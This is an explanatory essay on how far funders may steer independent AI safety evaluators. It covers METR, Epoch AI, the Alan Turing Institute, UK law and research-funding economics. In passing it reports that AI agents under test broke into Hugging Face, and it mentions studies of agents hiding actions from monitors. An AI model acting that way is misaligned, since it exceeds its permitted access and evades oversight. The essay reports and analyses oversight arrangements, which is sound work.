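# How far funders may direct independent AI safety research and evaluation bodies

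## What does it mean for a funder to direct an independent AI safety body?

An independent AI safety body is an organisation that studies or tests AI systems and does not belong to a company that builds them. Its staff may measure what a system can do, look for unintended behaviour, or check whether the developer's safeguards work. Few such bodies could cover their costs from what they sell. They depend on governments, foundations and AI companies for money, computing power and access to models that outsiders cannot otherwise reach. "Funder" here means whoever supplies any of these, because testing a model requires access to it as well as money for salaries.

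A funder directs a body when it decides something that the body's own staff or board would otherwise decide. It can do this openly, through a contract or a condition on a grant, or without giving any instructions, if the staff know that next year's support depends on this year's results.

Very different organisations are called "independent". METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US nonprofit that studies whether developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to a September 2026 profile in Business Standard, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022, and it had about 35 staff. Donations pay for nearly all of its work, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

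Epoch AI, also a nonprofit, collects data on AI progress and builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models. Most of its funding comes from donations, but it also does paid work for AI companies and governments. The Alan Turing Institute is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. It is legally a charity with its own trustees, but much of its money comes from the state, and in 2025 ministers pressed it to focus more on defence.

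The UK AI Security Institute looks similar but is legally a unit of a government department. No AI company can cut its budget, but it answers to ministers, who renamed it from "AI Safety Institute" in 2025. It also needs the companies' cooperation to see unreleased models. Its US counterpart obtained such access in 2024 through memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports.

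The terms on which funders support evaluators became a pressing question in the autumn of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and further incidents came to light afterwards. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that six technology companies then signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". It was not settled who would pay. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, already a large business customer, and said it would fund the work itself. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company said in the same announcement that the money ought to come from pooled or government sources, which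 did not yet exist. Publication terms were also unsettled, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent October and November agreeing them with one evaluator at a time.

### The forms of support

General support leaves the funder with the fewest decisions. The funder picks an organisation whose mission it likes, and the organisation decides how to spend the money on that mission. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in October 2026. The organisation has this freedom while the money lasts, but the funder still decides whether to give again. Coefficient Giving supplied about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch AI gives a figure. Its share of Epoch AI's total income is lower, because the list leaves out small gifts and the value of paid contracts. Even so, Coefficient Giving's decision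 not to renew would hurt Epoch AI badly, however few conditions it writes into its grants.

With a restricted grant, the funder chooses the project, and the recipient normally chooses how to carry it out. In March 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. Epoch AI may not spend that money on a mathematics benchmark, even if its staff come to think the benchmark matters more.

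A US cooperative agreement resembles a grant, except that the federal agency expects to take a substantial part in the work. Agency scientists might comment on a test plan or approve one stage before the next begins. The agency therefore has a say in how the work is done, which an ordinary grant would not give it.

Under a service contract, the funder is a customer that specifies a product and a deadline, and often who may own or see the result. METR has a small contract like this with the European AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to help with methods for assessing loss of control. Epoch AI has advised the same office and a UK ministry, and says its work for governments on sensitive topics cannot always be public. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and became the only AI company with access to the problems.

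METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which developers meter and bill the use of a model). Such in-kind support may constrain an evaluator more than cash does, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. They ask whether a provider can withdraw a resource at its own discretion. They count a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control, because once made it belongs to the evaluator for the funded period, but count a provider's credits as only partly so. An evaluator halfway through a study can finish it on a grant that won't be renewed, but not on an account that the provider has closed.

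### Six levels of direction

A funder can try to control an independent AI safety body at six levels. An instruction may be harmless at one level, while an equally firm one at another would be ruinous.

1. Broad purpose. "Study loss of control", the danger that AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. The European AI Office settles this much when it hires METR.
2. Research question. "Find out whether the company's monitoring would catch an agent that hides its actions, and leave the training data alone." When OpenAI signed up METR in November 2026, it stated that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.
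3. Method. "Test the finished model only, and finish by Friday." OpenAI describes independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams "apply their own methods". Time is part of a method, though. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and received four, according to NPR, while a standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary.
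4. Staff. "Send someone else." Mother Jones found that OpenAI approves each member of the outside team in many of its new agreements and can choose which employees the team may question.
5. Findings and their publication. "Do not publish this result." Under a contract described in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an AI company could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without its consent.
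6. Whether funding continues. "We will not renew." In a pilot assessment of four AI companies that METR ran in early 2026, any company could withdraw at any point before it approved the release of its own information, and METR would not reveal that it had left.

Power at one level can substitute for power at another. For example, a company that keeps the test short has less need to edit the report, since four days of testing will probably find fewer problems than twenty. Whoever picks the interviewees influences the answers. The threat of non-renewal affects everything else, including matters the agreement formally leaves to the evaluator.

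Control over an evaluator's findings threatens it more than control over its broad purpose, because other people must rely on its statements and mostly cannot check them. If a foundation pays a body to study only loss of control over AI, the body will publish nothing about biased hiring software. Readers can see that gap and another funder can fill it, but readers cannot see that a finding has been suppressed. Suppose an evaluator tests ten models, finds serious problems in three, and needs each developer's consent to publish. The public may see seven clean reports, all of them accurate, and conclude that serious problems are rare. If developers can also cut passages from reports, those seven lose their value too, because outsiders cannot tell whether a model was sound or its developer removed the faults from the report.

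Readers who knew that ten tests had taken place would at least wonder about the missing three, but a right to leave silently removes that clue. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out of the pilot, METR acknowledges that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and gives the silent exit as one reason. The companies could not veto the report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit certain reports for approval.

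Developers have legitimate reasons to want some say over publication. A report might show attackers how to get around a safeguard, and the companies told evaluators that they feared losing trade secrets if embedded staff later worked at a rival. A right to redact can address these concerns without giving the developer control over the evaluator's conclusions, provided it covers specified kinds of information and the evaluator may say that something is missing. Anthropic accepted roughly this arrangement with METR in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and safety evidence, as a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters.

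The case for worrying less about broad purpose is also weaker for a whole field than for a single evaluator, because another funder fills the gap only if funders have different priorities. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces money and careers among twelve evaluation organisations, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving by evidence and has long backed work on AI risk. He finds that the same donors and people recur. His map does not show that any donor changed a result, and he does not claim that it does. But if he is right about the overlap, a question that does not interest these donors may go unstudied by every body they support.

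### Financial, operational and editorial independence

A body can be independent in three separate ways. It is financially independent if no single funder, and above all no company it evaluates, can endanger it by withholding support. It is operationally independent if it can choose its staff and methods and run its tests without anyone else's permission. It is editorially independent if it decides what its reports conclude and when to publish them.

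In its 2026 pilot, METR had the first kind of independence from AI companies and much of the third, but it depended on them operationally. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of its past assessments as either a partnership or done with no company involvement. The assessment of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, is in the second group. When a model exists only inside a company, outsiders can't examine it unless the company gives them access. This dependence also affected what METR wrote. METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships had influenced which redactions it contested, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. It stands by its conclusions. A newspaper editor might make the same cuts for quality alone, so an outsider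 can't tell how much the relationship mattered.

Epoch AI takes money from AI companies, but before it accepts a partner it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. Even so, it acknowledges that OpenAI's exclusive access to its FrontierMath benchmark "has diminished confidence" in the scores of OpenAI's models, and says it made a mistake in how it disclosed OpenAI's funding. It has promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to offer AI companies equal access. The UK AI Security Institute has its own technical staff and is publicly funded, so it is financially independent of the companies it tests. But it has no board of its own to shield its publication decisions from ministers.

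Adan and colleagues examined twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa from 2022 to 2025. Authority over design did not bring more than partial independence in any of them without authority over computing, data, funding and model access. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and sustain tests. In one case, a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. They are listed among the report's authors, but there is no published evidence that Kenya ran the models.

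These freedoms don't guarantee that outsiders will believe the result. Bak-Coleman applies to the whole field the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew of every conflict of interest among the staff would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, which addresses part of his complaint. Career ties to the companies are harder to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies at some point, so a rule against all such ties might leave very few people able to do the work.

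### Two kinds of accountability

A funder that gives up direction may still want the body to account for its work afterwards. Use-of-funds accountability is a duty to show that the body spent the money honestly and on the agreed purpose. Epoch AI, for example, would show that it spent the $2.74 million on people, data and computing for the data-centre tracker. A disappointing result would not breach this duty. Performance accountability is a duty to show that the work was good, useful or worth its cost. Epoch AI would then have to show that the tracker's figures are accurate, that somebody uses them, or that a cheaper version would not have been enough.

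The first requires almost no knowledge of the research. METR's donors could audit all $71 million and still not know whether its tests measure what they are supposed to measure. The second requires somebody to judge the research, and it matters a great deal who does. An evaluated company that scores its evaluator on "usefulness" can mark down an unwelcome finding without asking for its removal. If nobody judges the research, careless work can continue to attract funding and reassure the public. Chris Painter, METR's president, has said that the organisation is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", but the public has no seat on its board and no grant to withhold.

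## Should a funder hold researchers to account for more than how they spend the money?

Funders are usually the only people who can ask an evaluator to account for its work and act on the answer, because the public has no grant to withhold. What they may fairly ask depends on the harm they want to prevent. Governments, foundations and AI companies can all claim some version of these eight interests.

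| Interest | Harm it prevents | Does use-of-funds accountability cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest spending | Theft, false invoices, one salary charged to two grants | Yes |
| Fidelity to the stated purpose | Money for a data-centre tracker pays for a mathematics benchmark | Yes |
| Research integrity | Invented data, hidden conflicts of interest | Only where the fraud is also a fraud on the budget |
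| Lawful conduct | Testers break into a system without permission | Only where the money itself goes on something illegal |
| Security of dangerous information | A report or a leak hands attackers a working method | No |
| No needless duplication | Two teams build the same test without knowing it | No |
| Value for money | A large grant buys work that a small one could have bought | No |
| The funder's reputation | The public blames the funder for a grantee's misconduct | No |

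An evaluator could therefore account for every pound and still test a model carelessly or leave instructions for making a pathogen on an open server. That is a serious gap, but a funder can close much of it without judging anyone's results. Before work starts, the funder can write rules on integrity, lawful conduct and security into the agreement, such as requiring the evaluator to declare conflicts of interest, get permission before attacking a system, and keep hazardous findings on secured machines. Whether the evaluator has broken these rules doesn't depend on how good the study was. These duties are separate from both use-of-funds accountability and performance accountability, so a scandal over leaked pathogen data would be an argument for better security rules, not for letting the funder grade findings.

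A funder can mostly deal with duplication when it decides what to support. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its model-training service. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists directions the company finds promising and invites other proposals, so applicants can see where the funder thinks the gaps are and still choose their own question. Funders also have to be careful about calling duplication needless in evaluation, because a second team repeating a test may be the only check on the first team's claim that a model is safe.

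Of a funder's interests, reputation is the most open to abuse. A foundation can reasonably object when a grantee fabricates results under its name. But an AI company's reputation also suffers when its model fails a test, and if that harm counted, the company would have a legitimate interest in suppressing every bad result. The interest must therefore be limited to how the body behaves and how it uses the funder's name.

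That leaves value for money, where the real disagreement lies, because a funder can protect it only through performance accountability.

### Expenditure responsibility

US tax law has detailed rules on accountability for how grant money is used. A private foundation, typically a charity funded by one family or company, must pay a tax on certain grants unless it exercises "expenditure responsibility" over them. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, this rule covers grants to other private foundations, social-welfare organisations and bodies without charitable status. It does not cover grants to publicly supported charities. A foundation would therefore have to follow the rule when funding a commercial evaluator, but not when funding a widely supported research charity.

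The foundation first makes a limited inquiry into who runs the organisation and what they have done before, enough to satisfy a reasonable person that the money will go to the proper purpose. The recipient then signs a commitment to repay anything it spends on other purposes, keep records and let the foundation inspect them, and report every year. It also promises not to spend the grant on influencing legislation or elections, so an evaluator that hopes its findings will change the law must pay for lobbying with other money. Finally, the foundation reports the grant's date, amount and purpose to the IRS, along with how much the recipient has spent and whether any of it went to other purposes.

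The IRS is strict about the paperwork. When one foundation left a grant off its annual return, the IRS treated the grant as taxable even though the foundation added it in a late amendment. The rule on the research itself is very relaxed. Under the Treasury regulation *Reg. 53.4945-5 Grants to Organizations*, a foundation is "not an insurer of the activity" it pays for. It may give general support. The recipient may depart from its original budget as long as the spending still serves the agreed purpose, and the foundation need not verify reports unless it has reason to doubt them. If a recipient diverts money for the first time, the foundation avoids the tax by trying to recover or restore the money and by withholding further payments until the recipient has promised to stop and taken extra precautions.

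The annual report must also describe progress towards the grant's purpose, which goes a little beyond the use of funds. But the rule does not penalise slow progress or make a grant taxable because an experiment failed or a report disappointed the donor. The recipient controls method, staff, findings and publication unless the foundation adds conditions of its own. Expenditure responsibility is a minimum that a donor can meet while knowing almost nothing about the science, and it does not stop a donor from demanding more.

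### When should researchers control their own work?

A donor who holds researchers to account only for how they spend the money is trusting them to use their freedom well. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, defended scientific freedom because he thought science produces order without a planner. *Why Academic Freedom?* (Organizations and Markets, 2010) observes that this argument has little force against officials who don't want to plan science, only to intervene a little.

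In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) model a scientist who can either follow the line of work most likely to lead to a product or pursue something that looks more interesting. Nobody knows in advance which the scientist will prefer. A university lets the scientist choose, while a firm tells the scientist to take the profitable line. Scientists dislike losing the choice, so the firm has to pay them more than a university does.

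Let p be the chance that the funder's line succeeds and V the value of success. Let a be the chance that a free researcher picks that line anyway, and d the extra pay that a researcher demands for giving up control. Leaving aside the basic salary, which is the same in both cases, a directed researcher is worth pV − d on average. A free researcher is worth apV, because work on the other line adds nothing to the project. Freedom is better when

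(1 − a)pV < d.

The left side is the value the funder expects to lose when researchers work on something else, and the right side is what it saves in pay. With p = 0.5, a = 0.6 and d = £40,000, the condition becomes 0.2V < £40,000, so freedom is better when V, the value of success, is less than £200,000. At V = £150,000, a free researcher is worth £45,000 to the funder and a directed one £35,000. At V = £300,000, the figures are £90,000 and £110,000, so the funder should take control.

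Aghion and colleagues write α for a and do not treat d as a separate number. If the firm forces a scientist onto the less attractive line, the scientist bears a personal cost z. This happens with probability 1 − α, so the extra pay is (1 − α)z. The factor 1 − α appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, which leaves pV < z. In the example, z is £100,000 and the threshold is again £200,000.

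The cancellation matters if anyone uses the formula to argue that like-minded researchers deserve more freedom. With d fixed, raising a from 0.6 to 0.8 doubles the threshold to £400,000. But researchers who usually agree with their funder also give up less when they accept its orders, so they ask for less. That lowers d to £20,000 and keeps the threshold at £200,000.

Most research has to pass through several stages before it is worth anything. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion after ten stages. If a project that succeeds at the first stage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing the other nine, it is then worth only about $10 million, so the savings from employing freer scientists, who cost less, matter much more than they will at the end. They prove that in such a sequence freedom should never follow control. For AI evaluation, this suggests that funders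 should leave a team alone while it works out how to detect a model that hides its intentions, and specify the task more tightly once the team is running an established test.

Taking control too early can also make success less likely. In one of the paper's worked examples, which has eight stages, a firm should take over after the third. If it takes over after the first, the chance of finishing falls from 7.8% to 4.4%, because the firm pays a higher wage and so hires fewer scientists. The example assumes that scientists who are free to choose their own work cost nothing, so the size of the drop means little, though the direction is plausible. In an extension of the model, a researcher who leaves the assigned line may discover another one worth pursuing. If new lines are worth £50,000 on average whenever this happens, the threshold in the earlier example rises from £200,000 to £300,000.

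The argument depends on researchers accepting lower pay in return for freedom. Aghion and colleagues rely on Scott Stern's 2004 study of biologists with new doctorates and several job offers, which estimated the pay difference at roughly 20–30% of salary. They think this understates the value of freedom, because scientists who would refuse to work for a firm at any salary never appear in data on competing offers. In AI, the difference would be hard to measure because companies may outbid nonprofits for reasons unrelated to control.

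A funder could leave researchers formally free but reward them for following its preferred line. In their model, Aghion and colleagues find that mild rewards can help, because they sway only the researchers who didn't much mind following that line. Rewards large enough to sway everyone generally cost more than employing researchers and telling them what to do. A funder that attaches heavy penalties to its performance targets may therefore pay more for control than it would by employing the researchers directly.

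In the model, V is the same whoever is in charge. That is reasonable for a drug, which works or fails regardless of who chose the experiments, but an evaluator's verdict is worth much less if outsiders know that the funder could have shaped it. Suppose that only a share s of the value survives under funder control. A directed evaluator is then worth psV − d, and freedom is better when (s − a)pV < d. If s is no larger than a, freedom is better however large V is, so high stakes, which are the best argument for control in the original model, no longer support it. With a = 0.6, this happens as soon as control destroys 40% of the verdict's value.

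How much is lost depends on who needs to believe the result. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the research company Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training, and that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI could direct that work closely without losing much. But OpenAI justifies the wider set of agreements on the grounds that independent public reports give people a clearer view, and for those reports s could be very low.

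The model also assumes that the funder prefers the line of research most likely to succeed. A foundation that knows less than its grantees may choose badly. A company being evaluated may know which line is most productive but prefer another, because the productive one would expose the company's faults.

### Howard Hughes and the NIH

A comparison of two ways of funding biologists gives some evidence on what happens when funders control researchers less. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, typically pays for a defined project for three to five years and is unforgiving of failure at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit, funds "people, not projects". It appoints most of its scientists for five years, lets them change direction, reviews them leniently the first time, and funds them for two more years if it decides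 to end their appointment.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), a working paper published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011, studied 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because the institute picks people who are already exceptional, the study compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in similar fields but still depended mainly on outside grants, especially from the NIH.

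To match the two groups, Azoulay and his co-authors first estimated each scientist's chance of a Howard Hughes appointment from their influential papers as head of a laboratory, NIH funding, sex, degree, type of laboratory and career stage. They then dropped four Howard Hughes scientists whom no prize winner resembled and 45 prize winners with almost no chance of selection, which left 69 Howard Hughes scientists and 348 prize winners. Finally, they gave more weight to the prize winners who looked most like Howard Hughes scientists, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date.

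On this measure, a Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% in the life sciences by 55%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. Appointees also published about 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper. We would expect more hits and more flops from people taking bigger risks, and the combination is harder to explain if Howard Hughes simply chose the best scientists.

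Selection may still explain some of the difference between the Howard Hughes scientists and those on NIH grants, because Howard Hughes did not choose by lottery and its judges may have spotted promise that publication records do not capture. Money may also explain some of it. The appointment came with a generous research budget, and the Howard Hughes scientists published no more papers per dollar than those on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to less exceptional scientists, and that the detailed feedback Howard Hughes gives would be hard to provide on a larger scale.

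The study is also not evidence against holding researchers to account for their performance. Howard Hughes judged performance seriously, but late. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second, which depended much more on what the scientist had produced. Each scientist submitted five papers of their own choosing and a short plan, then defended them before a panel of eminent scientists from outside the institute who had no stake in a particular result.

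The two groups' output stayed close together for about three years after appointment and diverged only after four or five, so a funder who measured results at the end of a three-year grant would have concluded that the freedom achieved nothing. Much AI safety funding is for shorter periods than that. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a programme that lasts less than five months and sets priority areas. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantive by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Although OpenAI does not ask for a favourable finding, a fellow with five months has good reason to avoid a method that might take a year to work.

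The higher rate of flops limits how far the result applies to evaluators. A hundred uninteresting biology papers do a field little harm, but an evaluator that misses a dangerous capability just before release may cause harm that no later success can undo. The Howard Hughes style of funding therefore suits inventing new tests much better than routinely running old ones.

### The case for judging performance

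The most pressing reason for a funder to ask for more than honest financial accounts is that the work may be weak. An evaluator whose test measures the wrong thing may be worse than no evaluator, because people who trust its results are less cautious than they would otherwise have been. Often only the funder can insist on a better test.

Organisations also drift from their original purpose. Suppose a foundation funds a body to study loss of control over AI, and the staff find that reports on chatbot manners attract more press and donors. They may gradually move towards that work through steps that each seem reasonable. If the foundation described the purpose broadly, none of these steps misuses the money. A narrower purpose would have prevented the drift, but the foundation would then have chosen the research question. A funder that gives up all judgement of performance is therefore likely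 to want tighter control at the start, and researchers may prefer having their performance judged to accepting that control.

Public funders have a further reason to ask what research achieved. Private donors may waste their own money, but a minister spends taxpayers' money that could have gone to hospitals. This is why a body such as the Alan Turing Institute has had to face a value-for-money review by UK Research and Innovation, the state's main research funder. Checking the invoices tells parliament little about what the money achieved.

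The usual reply is that outside scientists should judge the work. They know enough to recognise a bad test, and unlike an evaluated company they do not gain from a favourable verdict. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute shows that this can work. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend, has a similar arrangement, at least for choosing projects. It has more than £27 million for some 60 projects, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that a board of expert advisers leads it. About a fifth of the money, £5.6 million, comes from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI says that its contribution does not influence the selection process, Business Today's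 *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports. If so, the company does not control which projects win, though its decision whether to pay into later rounds still matters to the fund.

Outside review may not be enough, because outside scientists can all be wrong about the same idea. In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the NIH to support three projects, and its reviewers unanimously disliked the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH awarded the grant but urged him to drop that project. According to Azoulay and colleagues, he put almost all his effort into it, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work that followed. Under expenditure responsibility he would have done nothing wrong, provided the grant's stated purpose covered all three projects. By his own account, however, the NIH would have ended his funding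 if good data had come too late. We can't tell from one famous success how often reviewers are right to reject an idea, but it suggests that they should judge finished work and let researchers choose what to do next.

Independent reviewers may also be hard to find in so small a field. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services support the Alignment Project alongside OpenAI, and if Bak-Coleman is right about how often the same donors and people recur, few qualified reviewers may be free of ties to them. A funder that picks the reviewers and writes their questions can also recover much of the control it claims to have given up. If it asks whether the work was constructive instead of whether the method was sound, for example, it invites reviewers to judge how agreeable the evaluator was rather than the science. Reviewers who aren't allowed to see the confidential evidence behind a report can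 judge only how well it reads.

Even good reviewers cannot settle the taxpayers' claim. They can judge whether a test is sound, but not whether it deserves money that could have gone to hospitals. A public funder has to make that decision itself and answer for it. It can decide at the end of a funding period, using criteria it announced at the start, and publish the reviewers' assessment. A minister who closes a body for an unwelcome report would then have to do so against public evidence. A foundation that wants more than honest accounts can work in much the same way.

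An evaluated company has a weaker claim, because it could use a low score to punish an unwelcome finding. It may insist on honest billing and the rules of conduct. If it believes the evaluator was careless, it can publish its objections beside the report and let other scientists read both.

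## How far may the UK government direct institutes that it funds?

The UK government distributes much of its research money through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body created by the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*. One of UKRI's nine councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), provides the Alan Turing Institute's core funding. If a minister wants the Turing to study something else, the Act gives them power over UKRI but not over the institute, whose trustees have their own duties under charity law. The AI Security Institute has no such separation from ministers, because it is part of a government department.

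### The Haldane principle and ministers' powers

The Haldane principle, named after a 1918 report, is popularly understood to mean that scientists, not politicians, decide which research deserves public money. The 2017 Act defines it much more narrowly, as the principle that funding decisions on individual research proposals are best made after an assessment of their quality and likely impact, for example through peer review.

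The definition covers only individual proposals, so it does not protect a field, a programme or an institute. It places an evaluation before the decision but does not specify who decides. It also covers only decisions about what to fund, so it does not protect a researcher whose results a minister wants to suppress.

The principle's legal force is limited too. The secretary of state responsible for science must "have regard to" it when making a grant to UKRI, setting the grant's terms or directing how UKRI spends it. This obliges the minister to consider the principle properly, but not to follow it. A minister who never thought about it could lose in court, but a decision to put something else first would be far harder to challenge if the minister had considered the principle and explained why the other concern mattered more.

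Ministers have wide powers over UKRI. They can fund it on whatever terms they consider appropriate, divide the money among the councils and reclaim it if UKRI breaks the terms. UKRI must comply with any direction they give on how it allocates or spends the grant. Ministers can also ask UKRI for a strategy and change it before they approve it, and they can issue guidance that UKRI must take into account. Ministers' duty to consider the Haldane principle doesn't apply to the strategy or the guidance.

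Suppose a minister wants more research on loss of control over AI. She can insist on a strategy that gives the subject priority, move money to EPSRC and direct UKRI to spend £50 million on it, without deciding on any individual proposal. If 200 teams then apply, the Act favours having experts assess their proposals first. If she picked the team ranked fortieth because its findings were likely to suit the government, she would find the choice hard to defend.

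| Level of direction | Who decides under the 2017 Act |
|---|---|
| Broad purpose | Ministers, through UKRI's strategy, the split between councils and directions on spending |
| Research question | UKRI's councils, normally after expert review. Ministers must consider the Haldane principle before they intervene |
| Method | As for the research question, since reviewers assess a method when they assess a proposal's quality |
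| Staff | No general rule. Ministers may not set criteria for hiring academics through Research England's university funding |
| Findings and publication | No rule |
| Whether funding continues | Ministers for UKRI's total budget, and UKRI for each award, subject to any ministerial direction |

UKRI, in turn, may set its own terms for the organisations it funds, demand information from them and reclaim money if they break the terms. It can also commission studies of whether an activity it supports is efficient and effective, and whoever carries out the study may inspect the recipient's accounts. UKRI can therefore hold recipients accountable for how well they perform as well as for how they use its money.

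Parliament gave much stronger protection to the money that Research England, another of UKRI's councils, provides for research in universities. The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* prohibits ministers from attaching conditions to that money, or giving directions about it, that refer to particular research programmes or to the criteria for appointing academics. Any condition must also apply to every institution, or to every institution of a given description, which makes it hard to single out one university. The Act's point-in-time text shows that these rules were still in force in July 2023. They do not cover money from EPSRC, so they do not protect the Turing.

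Ministers have used the discretion that the Act leaves them. In November 2025 Liz Kendall, then science secretary, said that £8 billion of UKRI's £38.6 billion budget over five years would go to research on national priorities, and £14 billion to curiosity-led research. According to Times Higher Education's *Kendall* (2025), she denied that this breached the Haldane principle, which she said people had mischaracterised as a complete separation between public research and public policy. She was right on the wording of the Act, because setting aside a fifth of a budget for broad priorities isn't a decision on an individual proposal. Her critics were appealing to an older, broader convention, which a minister can weaken without breaking any law.

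### What charity trustees owe a state funder

A charity must exist for its own purposes. A government may found a charity and even have the power to appoint its trustees, but the charity must not exist to implement a government body's policies, as Solicitors Journal explains in *Enshrining the independence principle*. The charity must also remain independent once it is running, according to *The Independence of Charities from the State* by the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales.

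The duty falls on the trustees, who must do what they "(and no one else)" decide will best enable the charity to carry out its purposes, according to the Commission's *The essential trustee*. If they spend its funds on the wrong purposes, they may have to repay the money personally. The government's *Public service delivery rules for charities* states that charities must be independent even if the state supplies all or most of their funding. It also states that public authorities should not "unreasonably" influence or direct trustees, which leaves room for some influence. That guidance was written for charities that deliver public services, so it applies to research only by analogy.

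A funder may therefore ask for a change of subject, and trustees may agree to it. Suppose the government provides £20 million of a research charity's £45 million income, and will now offer it only for defence research. If defence research falls within the charity's purposes, the trustees may decide that a large institute with a narrow programme does more good than a small one with a broad programme. They may take into account the income they would lose by refusing, because a charity cannot pursue its purposes without money. But if they never consider refusing, and simply record that the minister requires the change, they have let somebody else decide, which could be a breach of duty even if the new programme is the same.

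Charity law covers all six levels of direction, including the broad purpose that the 2017 Act leaves to ministers. But it is hard to use as a defence against pressure, because outsiders rarely see how trustees reached a decision, and trustees who resist may lose most of their institute's income.

### The Alan Turing Institute from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 a panel carried out EPSRC's five-yearly review of the Turing and recommended five more years of funding, on conditions. In a response printed with EPSRC's *Alan Turing Institute QQR Final Report* (2024), the institute said that the most crucial condition was to change its governance, and that it had already rewritten its constitutional documents to meet EPSRC's and the panel's requirements. Jack reports in *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* that the panel also found that financial oversight could not give assurance about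 how the institute spent all its public money. The institute thus fell short on use-of-funds accountability, which is the least that any funder asks for.

The government announced £100 million for the Alan Turing Institute to work on challenges in areas such as health, the environment and defence. Spread over five years, that is £20 million a year. The institute's income in the year to March 2024 was £45 million, most of it from government, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). In its annual report, the Alan Turing Institute (2024) wrote of "the mandate provided by a new multi-year funding settlement". This wording suggests that the institute saw its funding as a source of its mandate, although a charity's mandate ought to come from its purposes.

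The institute was in trouble before ministers intervened in public. At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter saying they had no confidence in its leaders. In March 2025 the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that the institute would focus on a small number of problems, and in April the chief scientist said that only 22 of 104 projects would go forward.

In July 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Douglas Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute's trustees. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* quotes Kyle as saying that the institute should "reform itself further to prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", the last meaning AI capabilities that the country controls for itself. Kyle also suggested an overhaul of the leadership team. According to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security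 following Peter Kyle intervention*, he wrote that the institute's other work "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus.

Kyle wrote in the letter that the institute should continue to receive the funding it needed to carry out its reforms, but that further government investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" he had set out. He said its longer-term funding could be reviewed in 2026, and he wanted the reforms to make it less dependent on government money from 2026–27. Of the six levels of direction, he was therefore seeking influence over broad purpose, senior staff and whether funding continued. None of the published extracts concerns what the institute's reports should conclude.

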